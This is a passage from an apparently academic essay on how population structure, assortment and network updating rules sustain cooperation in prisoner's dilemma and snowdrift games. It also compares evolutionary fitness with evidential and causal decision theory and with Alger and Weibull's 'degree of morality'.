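where *N* is the population size and *w* is the strength of selection, meaning how much payoffs affect reproduction. The ratio is 1 when *r* is exactly 1/2. With 100 agents and *w* = 0.1, it is about 7 at *r* = 0.6 and about 1/7 at *r* = 0.4.

### Where assortment comes from

Kinship is the classic source of assortment. Relatives often inherit the same strategy, so an agent that mostly meets relatives mostly meets its own type. For a rare gene, *r* between full siblings is 1/2, which only just reaches the threshold for cooperation in the standard game.

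Limited movement has a similar effect even when individuals cannot recognise relatives. If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours tend to be kin. But these relatives also compete with each other for space, which can cancel the benefit of meeting cooperators.

Agents may instead recognise a cooperator by some signal before they play, which works only while defectors can't copy the signal. Or they may choose partners by experience, dropping those who defect. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* models agents on a network who can replace their links as well as change their strategies. In this model, cooperation can take over even when *b*/*c* is only 2, as in the standard game, if agents replace links quickly enough.

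### Pairing by detection

The philosopher Brian Skyrms works through a case in which cooperators recognise each other in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). Agents first meet at random. If two cooperators meet, they play. Everyone else returns to the pool, meets a second partner at random, and has to play.

If *x* is the share of cooperators at the start, their share of the second pool is *x*/(1 + *x*), since some have already paired off. That is also the chance that a defector ends up playing a cooperator. A cooperator has two chances to find another cooperator, and succeeds with probability 2*x*/(1 + *x*). So assortment is

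*r* = *x*/(1 + *x*)

Here, unlike in Grafen's model, *r* depends on how common cooperators are. When cooperators are rare, they seldom find each other and *r* is close to 0.

Skyrms uses payoffs of 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If *x* is the cooperators' share of the population, a cooperator earns 1.8*x*/(1 + *x*) and a defector earns (*x* + 0.6)/(1 + *x*), so cooperators do better only if *x* is above 0.75. They take over if they start at 80% of the population and die out if they start at 70%. Detection of this kind can protect cooperation once it is common but can't explain how it became common.

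In the standard game it can't even do that, because *r* stays below 1/2 for every mixed population. But if cooperators have *n* chances to find each other before the remaining players must play, *r* rises to *nx*/(1 + *nx*), and cooperation spreads in the standard game when *x* is above 1/*n*. That threshold is half the population with two chances and a tenth with ten.

### A row of neighbours

Skyrms's other model puts agents in a row, where each plays only those next to it. Isolated cooperators die out, but a block of four can grow. To see why, suppose that each agent plays both of its neighbours, then looks up to two places in each direction and copies the strategy of whoever earned most. With the same payoffs as before, a block of four cooperators among defectors earns:

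| D | D | C | C | C | C | D | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The two defectors at the border earn more than the cooperators beside them. But each also sees an inner cooperator earning 1.8, so both switch to cooperating and the block grows to six. The cooperators at the edge see the same inner cooperators and keep cooperating. A lone cooperator earns 0 between two defectors who earn 1.6 each, so it becomes a defector.

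Under these rules, defection never disappears completely. A single defector among cooperators earns 2, more than anyone else, so the two nearest agents on each side copy it. The number of defectors then falls from five to three to one, as inner cooperators earn more than those at the border, and the cycle repeats.

Cooperators spread only if an inner cooperator earns more than a defector at the border. With benefit *b* and cost *c*, this means 2(*b* − *c*) must exceed *b*, so *b* must be more than twice *c*. In the standard game, *b* is exactly twice *c*, so both agents earn 4 and neither type spreads.

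### Cooperation on networks

In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Robert May used a similar rule on a square grid, where each agent copied its most successful neighbour. The results depended on the payoffs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with *R* = 1.1, *P* = 0.1 and *S* = 0, everyone soon defects if defecting against a cooperator earns 2.8. If it earns 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexist, and some small patches switch between cooperation and defection forever.

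Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a condition that covers many networks at once. Selection favours cooperation if

*b*/*c* > *k*

where *k* is the number of neighbours each agent has, or the average number if it varies. The fewer the neighbours, the easier it is for cooperation to spread.

Selection favours cooperation when a single cooperator, placed at random in a population of *N*, has a greater than 1/*N* chance that its descendants will eventually fill the population. A single agent would have a chance of exactly 1/*N* if strategies made no difference to reproduction. In a population of 100, the cooperator's chance might be only slightly above 1%, so most lone cooperators would still fail.

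The rule assumes that the population is much larger than *k*, that the network doesn't change, and that selection is weak, so payoffs from the game have only a small effect on fitness. It also assumes death–birth updating, in which a random agent dies at each step and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Nowak and colleagues point out that this can also describe learning, where an agent gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy a successful neighbour.

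When an individual dies, a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place may compete to fill it. Each has *k* − 1 other neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector does, because offspring settle next to their parents. This adds *b* to the cooperator's payoff, but cooperating reduces its payoff by *c* for each of its *k* neighbours, including the one that just died. The cooperator therefore has the higher average payoff if *b* > *ck*.

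Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule using an approximation and tested it in simulations of 100 and 500 agents, running each case a million times. The rule fit the simulations well, especially for the larger populations, and fit worst where the number of neighbours varied and the average was high. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs (2011)* later gave a rigorous derivation for networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

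In the standard game *b*/*c* is 2, so the rule does not predict cooperation on a four-neighbour grid, where the ratio must exceed 4. It does not predict cooperation on a ring either, because each agent has two neighbours and the ratio must exceed 2. One of the games that Kundu and colleagues gave to language models, with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for a lone defector, has a ratio of 5, which is above the grid's threshold.

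Some uneven networks have a lower threshold than their average number of neighbours suggests. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure (2016)* shows how to calculate the exact threshold for any network under weak selection. A star, in which every agent is linked only to a central hub, never favours cooperation at any ratio. But if the hubs of *m* large stars are linked to each other, the threshold is (3*m* − 1)/(2*m* − 2). With two stars that is 2.5, with four it is about 1.83, and with many it approaches 1.5. So four joined stars can sustain cooperation in the standard game, even though a single star can't.

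### The order of birth and death

Whether population structure sustains cooperation depends largely on how agents replace each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues also study imitation updating, where a random agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, and birth–death updating, where an agent reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

| Updating | Condition for cooperation | Ring | Four-neighbour grid |
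|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | *b*/*c* > *k* | above 2 | above 4 |
| Imitation | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | above 4 | above 6 |
| Birth–death | none | never | never |

Under birth–death updating, a cooperator and a defector at the border compete directly to reproduce. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. They therefore receive the same benefits, and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help its neighbours. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, show that under weak selection, birth–death updating never favours cooperation on a regular network, however many cooperators there are at the start and however they are arranged.

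Assortment alone therefore doesn't determine whether cooperation spreads. On a four-neighbour grid, the extra cooperating neighbour gives an *r* of 1/3, so the assortment rule predicts that cooperation spreads when *b*/*c* is above 3. The actual threshold is 4 under death–birth updating, and no value of *b*/*c* is high enough under birth–death updating. The assortment rule compares each type with the whole population, but agents on a network compete mainly with their neighbours, whom they also help.

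But pure birth–death updating may be unusual. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out that natural populations don't strictly follow either order, and study a mixture of the two. Any share of death–birth steps lets structure favour cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough, though a small share requires a very high ratio.

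### The snowdrift game

Population structure can also make cooperation rarer. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth *b* to each driver and costs *c* in work, which they split if both shovel. Both get home even if only one shovels. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, each driver gets 1.5 if both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 2.

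Each driver does better to shovel if the other won't, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. Hauert's *Evolutionary Dynamics* gives their equilibrium share as 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*), which is two-thirds with these payoffs.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that putting the players on a grid often lowered this share. When shovelling took enough effort, cooperators disappeared from the grid, although they would have survived with random partners. According to Hauert's tutorial site EvoLudo, cooperators on a grid form compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, which limit their contact with defectors, but thin branching filaments in the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so an agent among cooperators gains by defecting. The resulting filaments leave cooperators exposed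 to defectors on both sides.

Cooney and colleagues prove that raising assortment (*r*) by itself helps cooperators in snowdrift games as well as prisoner's dilemmas. With the payoffs above, an *r* of 0.1 raises their share in a large population from 67% to 78%. A grid raises *r*, but it also determines whom each agent competes with and which local patterns can form. The strength of selection matters too. Zukewich and colleagues find that when selection is weak and at least some steps are death–birth, structure never inhibits cooperation, even in the snowdrift game.

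### People on fixed networks

Ohtsuki and colleagues predicted that people should cooperate more when they have fewer connections, and suggested testing this. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) reports an early experiment on a grid, in which cooperation fell to a low level but did not vanish.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) then ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 people, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They put 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, players chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. A player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 against a defector. Simulations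 of imitating agents had predicted a lot of cooperation with payoffs like these, especially on the uneven network.

Cooperation started at around 60% on both networks and fell to around 30%. Over all rounds, it averaged 37% on the grid and 41% on the uneven network, according to figures in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026). Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similar overlap between the networks when language models replaced the players.

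The same people then played a version in which their neighbours changed every round. Average cooperation was 29% on the grid and 32% on the uneven network, about 8 points lower than with fixed neighbours. This difference is hard to interpret because everyone had played the fixed version first, when some of the cooperation came from players' optimism in the opening rounds, and because only fixed neighbours can retaliate.

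The shape of the network made so little difference because neighbours' earnings, which the players could see, didn't predict what the players did next. Their choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on what they had just done themselves. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected mostly kept defecting, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when many neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call such players moody conditional cooperators. A minority cooperated or defected almost regardless of what others did.

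In evolutionary models of networks, cooperative clusters grow because individuals copy successful strategies, so the clusters cannot grow if people don't copy success. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity (2012)* tests this reasoning in simulations that replace imitation with the rules people had followed in the earlier grid experiment. In these simulations, networks produced the same level of cooperation as a well-mixed population, and the large experiment later had the same result.

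People may instead have been weighing their own gain against conforming to what others around them do. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior (2016)* fits a model of this trade-off to the same experiment, and the model also reproduces the decline in cooperation on both networks. Conformity and conditional cooperation predict much the same behaviour when neighbours cooperate, so we may not be able to tell from the choices alone which motive people had.

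*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties (2018)* argues that fixed neighbours may instead help because people who meet repeatedly can return each other's cooperation. This was difficult in the large experiment, where a player who wanted to punish one defector had to defect on every neighbour, including the cooperators. Later work found more cooperation on fixed networks when people could choose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour.

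The experiment also didn't directly test *b*/*c* > *k*, because cooperating cost 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, which left no single value for *c*. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), David Rand and colleagues varied benefits, costs and numbers of neighbours, and found that cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when *b*/*c* exceeded the number of neighbours, and declined otherwise. So network structure can affect whether people cooperate, but not necessarily for the reason in the evolutionary model. People with fixed neighbours can reciprocate, and when *b*/*c* is high, the cost of reciprocating is small relative to the benefit.

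### Agents that notice the structure

Agents with a fixed strategy can't respond to any of this. Suppose an agent divides its time equally between two markets playing the standard game, each with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. In one, *r* is 0.8, so cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors 1.2. In the other, *r* is 0.2, so cooperators earn 1.2 and defectors 1.8. An agent that always cooperates or always defects averages 1.5. If partners are matched by how they act in each market, an agent that notices the difference and cooperates only in the first market averages 1.8.

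Suppose instead that matching depends on location, and that an agent in the first market is located where a cooperator would be, with partners who cooperate 90% of the time. If it cooperates, it earns 1.8. If it realises that its neighbours will stay where they are whatever it does this round, it can defect and earn 2.8. A CDT agent would defect here, but hardwired cooperators never do.

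## Are the two hypotheses the same claim in different words?

In the standard game, cooperators spread when assortment, *r*, is above 1/2, and agents that reason about similarity cooperate when *s* is above 1/2. Brian Skyrms explained this kind of agreement in 1994 by pointing out that, when pairing isn't random, a strategy's expected fitness has the same formula as the expected utility that EDT assigns to an act. But the hypotheses differ, because the probabilities in the fitness formula are facts about who meets whom, while those in the EDT formula are an agent's beliefs.

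### One formula, two uses

In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms imagines two players, Max and Moritz, who face the payoffs of his detection model (0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator). Max thinks Moritz is as likely to cooperate as to defect. He also thinks they are alike, so that whatever he does, there is a 90% chance Moritz will do the same.

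If Max uses the unconditional probability of 50%, as CDT does, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so he should defect. If he uses probabilities conditional on his own act, as EDT requires, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so he should cooperate.

We get the same four payoffs if we replace Max and Moritz with a large population of hardwired agents, which have no beliefs. Half of them cooperate, and each type meets its own kind 90% of the time. Cooperators earn 0.81 on average and defectors earn 0.64, so cooperators spread. With random pairing, cooperators would earn 0.45 and defectors 0.8, so cooperators would die out.

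Both calculations use the formula

*F*(*A*) = Σ P(*B* given *A*) × *V*(*A*, *B*)

where *V*(*A*, *B*) is the payoff from playing *A* against a partner who plays *B*, and the sum runs over everything the partner might play. In EDT, P(*B* given *A*) is how confident the agent is that its partner will do *B* if it does *A* itself. In the population, it is the fraction of *A*-players' partners who play *B*.

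*Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms, 2002) has a slogan for each case. Random pairing goes with Leonard Savage, whose decision theory uses unconditional probabilities, and correlation goes with Richard Jeffrey, who set out EDT in *The Logic of Decision*.

### How *r*, *s* and *q* correspond

The three measures of likeness have these thresholds in the standard game:

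| Measure | What it describes | Cooperation pays when |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | How much likelier cooperators are than defectors to meet cooperators | *r* > 1/2 |
| *s* | The believed chance that a partner would make the same switch | *s* > 1/2 |
| *q* | The believed chance that a partner acts the same way | *q* > 3/4 |

Because *q* also counts chance matches, it is 1/2 when half the population cooperates and pairing is random, even though *r* is 0.

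To convert one measure into another, let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets its own type with probability *x* + *r*(1 − *x*), and a defector meets its own type with probability 1 − *x* + *rx*. When *x* is 1/2, both equal (1 + *r*)/2. An agent whose beliefs fit the population then has

*q* = (1 + *r*)/2

so an *r* of 1/2 corresponds to a *q* of 3/4. In the population version of Max and Moritz, *r* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9.

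At any other proportion, cooperators and defectors have different chances of meeting their own type (unless assortment is perfect), so no single *q* describes both. In the earlier example, where *r* is 0.6 and a tenth of the population cooperates, the chance is 64% for cooperators and 96% for defectors. Cooperators earn more, even though 64% is below the threshold of 3/4 for *q*. An EDT agent should instead compare that threshold with the average of the two chances, which is still (1 + *r*)/2, or 80% here.

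An agent could easily get *q* wrong by counting how often partners act alike. In a well-mixed population where a tenth of agents cooperate, 82% of meetings are between agents of the same type, nearly all of them defectors. If an agent used 0.82 as its *q*, it would expect 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting, so it would cooperate. But its partners are random, so cooperating would actually earn it 0.2 on average, while defecting would earn it 1.2.

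### What do evolved agents seem to want?

Biologists often predict what will evolve by asking what a rational individual would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification, and argued in 1998 that it fails in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A rational individual defects because defecting is better for it whatever the other player does, yet selection favours cooperation if cooperators meet each other often enough. Rational deliberation and natural selection can therefore favour different actions when agents' behaviour is correlated.

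Sober's argument depends on rational agents following the dominance principle, which he acknowledged some decision theories reject. An EDT agent that believed in the same correlation would choose what selection favours. The difference Sober found between evolution and deliberation is therefore the familiar difference between EDT and CDT.

Another way to close the gap is to keep causal reasoning and change what the agent wants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that evolved individuals behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives as well as on itself. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) tests this idea by comparing what evolves with the Nash equilibria of a game between rational players with a given goal.

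They consider three goals. The players might want only their own payoff. They might want their own payoff plus *r* times their partner's, which is how Okasha and Martens define inclusive fitness here. Or they might maximise a mixture that Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. It gives weight *r* to what the player would get if its partner did the same as it does, and weight 1 − *r* to what it gets given what its partner actually does. In the standard game with *r* = 0.6, the values are:

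| Outcome | Own payoff | Own payoff + 0.6 × partner's | Grafen's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

A player that cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting. A player with either of the other goals does better by 0.2 if it cooperates, whatever its partner does. In general, for benefit *b* and cost *c*, this difference is *rb* − *c*, so rational players with these goals cooperate exactly when *rb* > *c*, which is also the condition for cooperators to spread.

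The same evolved behaviour therefore fits at least two descriptions. The agent might be selfish and reason evidentially, or it might reason causally and care about its partner. Anyone who saw only its choices in this game couldn't tell which. So the fact that cooperation evolves under the condition EDT gives is no evidence that evolution produces EDT agents.

Biologists have a similar choice. They can count the help an individual receives (the direct-fitness approach) or the help it gives, weighted by relatedness (the inclusive-fitness approach). With *r* = 0.6, a cooperator in the standard game receives 1.2 more than a defector does on average. It also gives 2, which counts as 1.2 after weighting. Subtracting the 1 it gives up by cooperating leaves a gain of 0.2 either way. Skyrms argues that the two approaches must agree, since the good that one average cooperator does another equals the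 good it gets back.

In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Johannes Martens accepts that the direct and inclusive fitness approaches are mathematically equivalent but argues that inclusive fitness gives a better account of causes. An agent that inherits a tendency to help may receive more help without having caused any of it, so the direct approach is ambiguous about what causes what. Inclusive fitness separates the causes, and Martens compares its structure to that of CDT. The dispute affects how we explain the spread of cooperation, but both approaches predict that cooperation spreads under the same conditions.

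### When payoffs don't add up

The standard game is additive, meaning the cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on what the partner does. In games that aren't additive, inclusive fitness can give the wrong answer.

In an example from Skyrms, clones always meet their own type. Each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperators therefore get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation takes over. But if each clone adds its partner's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 and defecting on a cooperator is worth 8. This suggests that defectors should do well among cooperators and the population should settle at a mixture, even though clones of different types never meet.

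Skyrms avoids the mistake by correcting a strategy's average fitness rather than each payoff in the table. When nearly everyone cooperates, a defector would earn 7 under random pairing. But it meets only defectors, so the correction is 2 − 7 = −5, and its fitness is 2.

Okasha and Martens find that Grafen's mixture still gives the right answer in prisoner's dilemmas that aren't additive, whereas inclusive fitness does not. Take the earlier game with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. Setting *r* or *s* to 0.4 in the last column gives:

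| | Full defection is stable | Full cooperation is stable | Cooperation at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired types with assortment *r* | up to 1/3 | from 1/2 | 33% |
| Rational players using Grafen's mixture | up to 1/3 | from 1/2 | 33% |
| Rational players maximising inclusive fitness | up to 1/4 | from 2/3 | 43% |
| Agents that believe in similarity *s* | up to 1/4 | from 2/3 | 43% |

So *r* and *s* have the same threshold in the standard game but different ones here. At 0.55, for example, hardwired cooperators take over the population, while agents that reason about similarity still defect about a quarter of the time.

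The difference arises because reasoning agents can randomise. An agent that considers cooperating 90% of the time supposes that a similar partner would also switch to 90%. But the two would randomise separately, so sometimes one would cooperate while the other defected. When a hardwired agent meets its own type, their acts always match. This has no effect in the standard game, because the payoffs are additive.

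*Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) extends the result for Grafen's mixture to every symmetric game with two players and two actions, then gives a counterexample with three actions. In that game, the most cooperative action earns 4 against itself, and rational players can settle on it whatever *r* is. In the evolving population, whether the type that plays this action does best depends on *r*. At *r* = 1/4, for instance, it does best only if it makes up more than a third of the population.

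This counterexample is weaker than it looks. By Paternotte's own formulas, the most cooperative type does best whenever it makes up more than half the population, even at *r* = 0, so it is stable once it is common, as the rational analysis predicts. A higher *r* lets it spread from a smaller share, but showing that an equilibrium exists doesn't show how a population would reach it.

### Changing assortment and false beliefs

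Okasha and Martens also assume that *r* stays the same as the population evolves. If it changed, a goal that included *r* would change with it. One could then fit almost any behaviour by adjusting the goal, so the claim that agents act as if they were maximising something would be trivial.

In Skyrms's detection model *r* does change, and defectors do better than cooperators once cooperators fall below 75% of the population. An EDT agent that tracked the population would switch to defecting at that point, but a hardwired cooperator couldn't. An EDT agent that had learned its probabilities when cooperators made up 80% of the population, and never revised them, would still cooperate at 70% and do worse than a defector.

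An agent can also have false beliefs in a stable population. Suppose half of a well-mixed population cooperates, but an EDT agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner will match it. In the standard game, it expects 1.8 from cooperating but earns 1 on average. It would have averaged 2 by defecting.

The opposite mistake can also lower the agent's payoff. Suppose the agent is in a population where *r* really is 0.8 and partners are matched by what they do, but it believes that its partner's choice is unrelated to its own. It defects and earns 1.2, when it could have earned 1.8 by cooperating.

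EDT evaluates acts by the agent's own probabilities, so both agents choose rationally by its standards. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) calls this subjective rationality, meaning that an agent's choices make sense given how it represents its situation, even if they look irrational to an observer who sees only the external rewards. Whether selection would correct such mistakes is a separate question, because selection depends on the rewards agents actually receive.

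### When deliberation removes the correlation

The correlation might also disappear while the agent is deciding. Jeffrey himself proposed that an agent should judge its options by the probabilities it expects to have once it has decided. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best by those probabilities.

Suppose Max has decided to cooperate. His decision is evidence about Moritz, so he is now 90% sure that Moritz will cooperate. If switching to defection at the last moment would tell him nothing more about Moritz, defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, while cooperating is worth 0.81. His decision to cooperate is therefore not ratifiable. If he has instead decided to defect, he thinks there is only a 10% chance that Moritz will cooperate. Defecting is then worth 0.64 and cooperating 0.09, so he has no reason to change his mind.

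This argument assumes that Max could change his decision at the last minute without Moritz doing the same. If Moritz is so similar to Max that he would make the same change, their choices remain correlated and cooperation is ratifiable.

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave a more general reason to expect the correlation to disappear. Suppose a common cause, such as a shared upbringing, makes two agents act alike. Eells argued that if the agents are rational, the cause can affect their acts only through their beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the common cause that its act could provide, so it learns nothing more about its partner from the act, and EDT and CDT recommend the same act. This argument is called the metatickle defence because the agent's knowledge of its own mind reveals the common cause before it acts, as a telltale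 tickle would.

But an agent might not reach this state just by thinking, as Skyrms showed in a model discussed in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023). At each moment in the model, the agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act looks better. The correlation is strong while the agent is undecided and fades as it becomes sure of what it will do.

In a version for the standard game, let *y* be the agent's current probability that it will end up cooperating. Suppose the agent estimates that its partner is more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if the agent defects, by a difference of 4*y*(1 − *y*). This difference is 1 when the agent is evenly split and 0 when it is certain either way. Cooperating looks better when the difference is above 1/2, which is when *y* is between about 15% and 85%.

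An agent that starts in this range becomes more inclined to cooperate until its probability of cooperating reaches 85%. It stops there because the two acts look equally good. If it became any more certain that it would cooperate, the correlation would weaken and defecting would look better. An agent that starts below 15% becomes certain that it will defect. So the outcome of deliberation depends on where the agent starts, and EDT and CDT can disagree.

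Huttegger objects that, in Skyrms's model, the correlation can persist even after deliberation has ended. Once the agent has learned everything it can about its own attitudes, the correlation should be gone, even if the agent is still undecided. He therefore lets the correlation fade as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is inclined to do. In Newcomb's problem, this agent may lean towards taking one box at first but ends up taking both from nearly every starting point. Likewise, in the standard game, the agent may lean towards cooperating while the difference is above 1/2, but it turns towards defecting once the difference falls below that and ends up certain to defect.

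Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, so his model doesn't reconcile them in every case. It also works less well in games without a dominant act. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) applies the model to a traveller who will die if she is in the same city as Death tomorrow. Death is good at predicting where she will go, so whichever city she leans towards looks like the worse choice. Khan finds that EDT and CDT agree here only under questionable assumptions about how the correlation fades, whereas in Newcomb's problem the way it fades doesn't affect the result. The snowdrift game between near-copies has a similar instability, because leaning towards shovelling is evidence that the other driver will shovel, which makes shovelling look less worthwhile.

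Hardwired agents don't deliberate, so none of this affects them. If cooperators meet cooperators 90% of the time, they still benefit from it. Skyrms describes an evolutionary counterpart of ratifiability, which is roughly that a strategy still does best when nearly everyone uses it. With Max and Moritz's payoffs, cooperation passes this test if cooperators can detect each other, because they earn nearly 0.9 and a rare defector earns about 0.8, though Max's decision to cooperate failed Jeffrey's test with the same payoffs.

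### A CDT agent among cooperators

Population structure can therefore produce cooperation among unthinking agents, as EDT does among reasoning ones, but it doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose half of a population cooperates in the standard game and *r* is 0.6. Hardwired cooperators earn 1.6 and hardwired defectors earn 1.4, so cooperation spreads. A CDT agent might know all this and still defect, because defecting earns it more whatever its partner does.

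If other agents could see what the CDT agent did and then choose whether to play with it, its act would affect whom it met, and it might cooperate to attract better partners.

An EDT agent in this population cooperates if it believes its act is as informative about its partner as a hardwired agent's type is about that agent's partner. But if it knows that agents are paired by location or by the company that made them, and that its choice gives no further evidence about its partner, it defects like the CDT agent. A high *r* among the other agents therefore isn't enough to make an EDT agent cooperate either.

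In a population of only CDT agents, everyone defects in a single round of the standard game. There are no cooperators to bring together, so changing who meets whom has no effect. If a few hardwired cooperators enter, *r* is above 1/2, and CDT agents are paired like other defectors, cooperation spreads as the cooperators replace the CDT agents. The remaining CDT agents still defect.

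## Which ways of deciding survive in an evolving population?

Selection can act on how agents decide as well as on hardwired behavior. If users keep the AI agents that earn them the most, a decision procedure that earns more will become more common, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

### Selection on what agents want

In *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), each agent maximises its own utility function, or type, which could be selfish, altruistic or almost anything else, but types spread according to the payoffs agents earn in the game. Agents can't see each other's types or choose their partners.

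One family of utility functions mixes self-interest with the question "what if everyone did this?":

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against a partner who plays *y*. The function has the same form as Grafen's mixture, with a weight κ (kappa) in place of *r*, but *x* and *y* can also be randomised strategies. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality. It ranges from 0, where the agent is selfish, to 1, where the agent ignores what its partner does and picks the strategy that would be best if both played it. They compare choosing this way to following Kant's categorical imperative.

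Their main result is that selection favours a κ equal to *r*, the assortment of the matching process. Agents with this κ resist any rare newcomers that behave differently, as long as they have a single best response to each other. If a population settles on any other behaviour, some newcomer can invade it.

To see why, imagine rare mutants that play *y* in a population that plays *x*. A mutant meets another mutant with probability *r* and an ordinary resident otherwise, so on average it earns

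(1 − *r*) × π(*y*, *x*) + *r* × π(*y*, *y*)

This is the utility function above with κ = *r*. Residents who maximise it choose the act that would earn a mutant the most, so no mutant can do better.

In the standard game with *r* = 0.6, cooperating residents earn 2. A rare defector meets another defector 60% of the time and earns 1.8, so defection does not spread. If the residents defect, they earn 1 while a rare cooperator earns 1.2, so cooperation spreads. In general, agents in this game cooperate when κ is above 1/2.

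The threshold for similarity, *s*, was also 1/2, and the two formulas are identical here. If an agent thinks its partner would make the same switch with probability *s*, it values switching to *x* at (1 − *s*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *s* × π(*x*, *x*). *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets κ similarly, as the probability that each other person switches to one's own strategy. κ and *s* also have the same two thresholds in the earlier game with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

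We can therefore interpret the result as selection favouring agents that behave as if they believed in a similarity equal to the real assortment. But as with Grafen's mixture, this is not evidence that selection favours evidential reasoning, because causal reasoners with these goals would behave the same way.

Alger and Weibull (2016) later extended the result to groups of any finite size.

### What selection can't distinguish

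Selection acts on behaviour, so it can't separate types that behave alike. In the standard game with *r* = 0.6, agents with κ = 0.6, agents with κ = 1 and hardwired cooperators all cooperate and earn the same. With *r* = 0.3, selection favours agents with κ = 0.3, but these agents defect, so selfish agents survive alongside them.

Differences in κ are more likely to affect behaviour when a game offers more options. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two agents each choose how much to contribute to a shared project, and a higher κ always means a larger contribution. Selection can then favour a particular κ over nearby values, but it still can't favour an agent that calculates its contribution over one hardwired to give the same amount.

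*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a similar point about models in which agents know each other's preferences. In these models, caring about others can benefit an agent because it credibly commits the agent to certain behaviour. But if agents can also commit to an act regardless of what they believe about their partner, caring about others is no longer the only stable strategy.

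"Morality" in this sense also differs from kindness. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who picks A gets 2 and the one who picks B gets 1. In a country where everyone picks A, a selfish visitor picks B, and the local player gets 2. A visitor with κ = 1 picks each option half the time, because that would be best if both players did it, and the local player gets only 1 on average.

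The stability result has a technical weakness, which Alger and Weibull acknowledge in a footnote. They count a type as stable if it earns more than the mutants in every equilibrium, so a type also counts as stable when no equilibrium exists. In some games, this could affect whether selection favours morality or altruism. It makes no difference in the standard game, where an altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight above 1/2 also cooperates.

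### Visible groups

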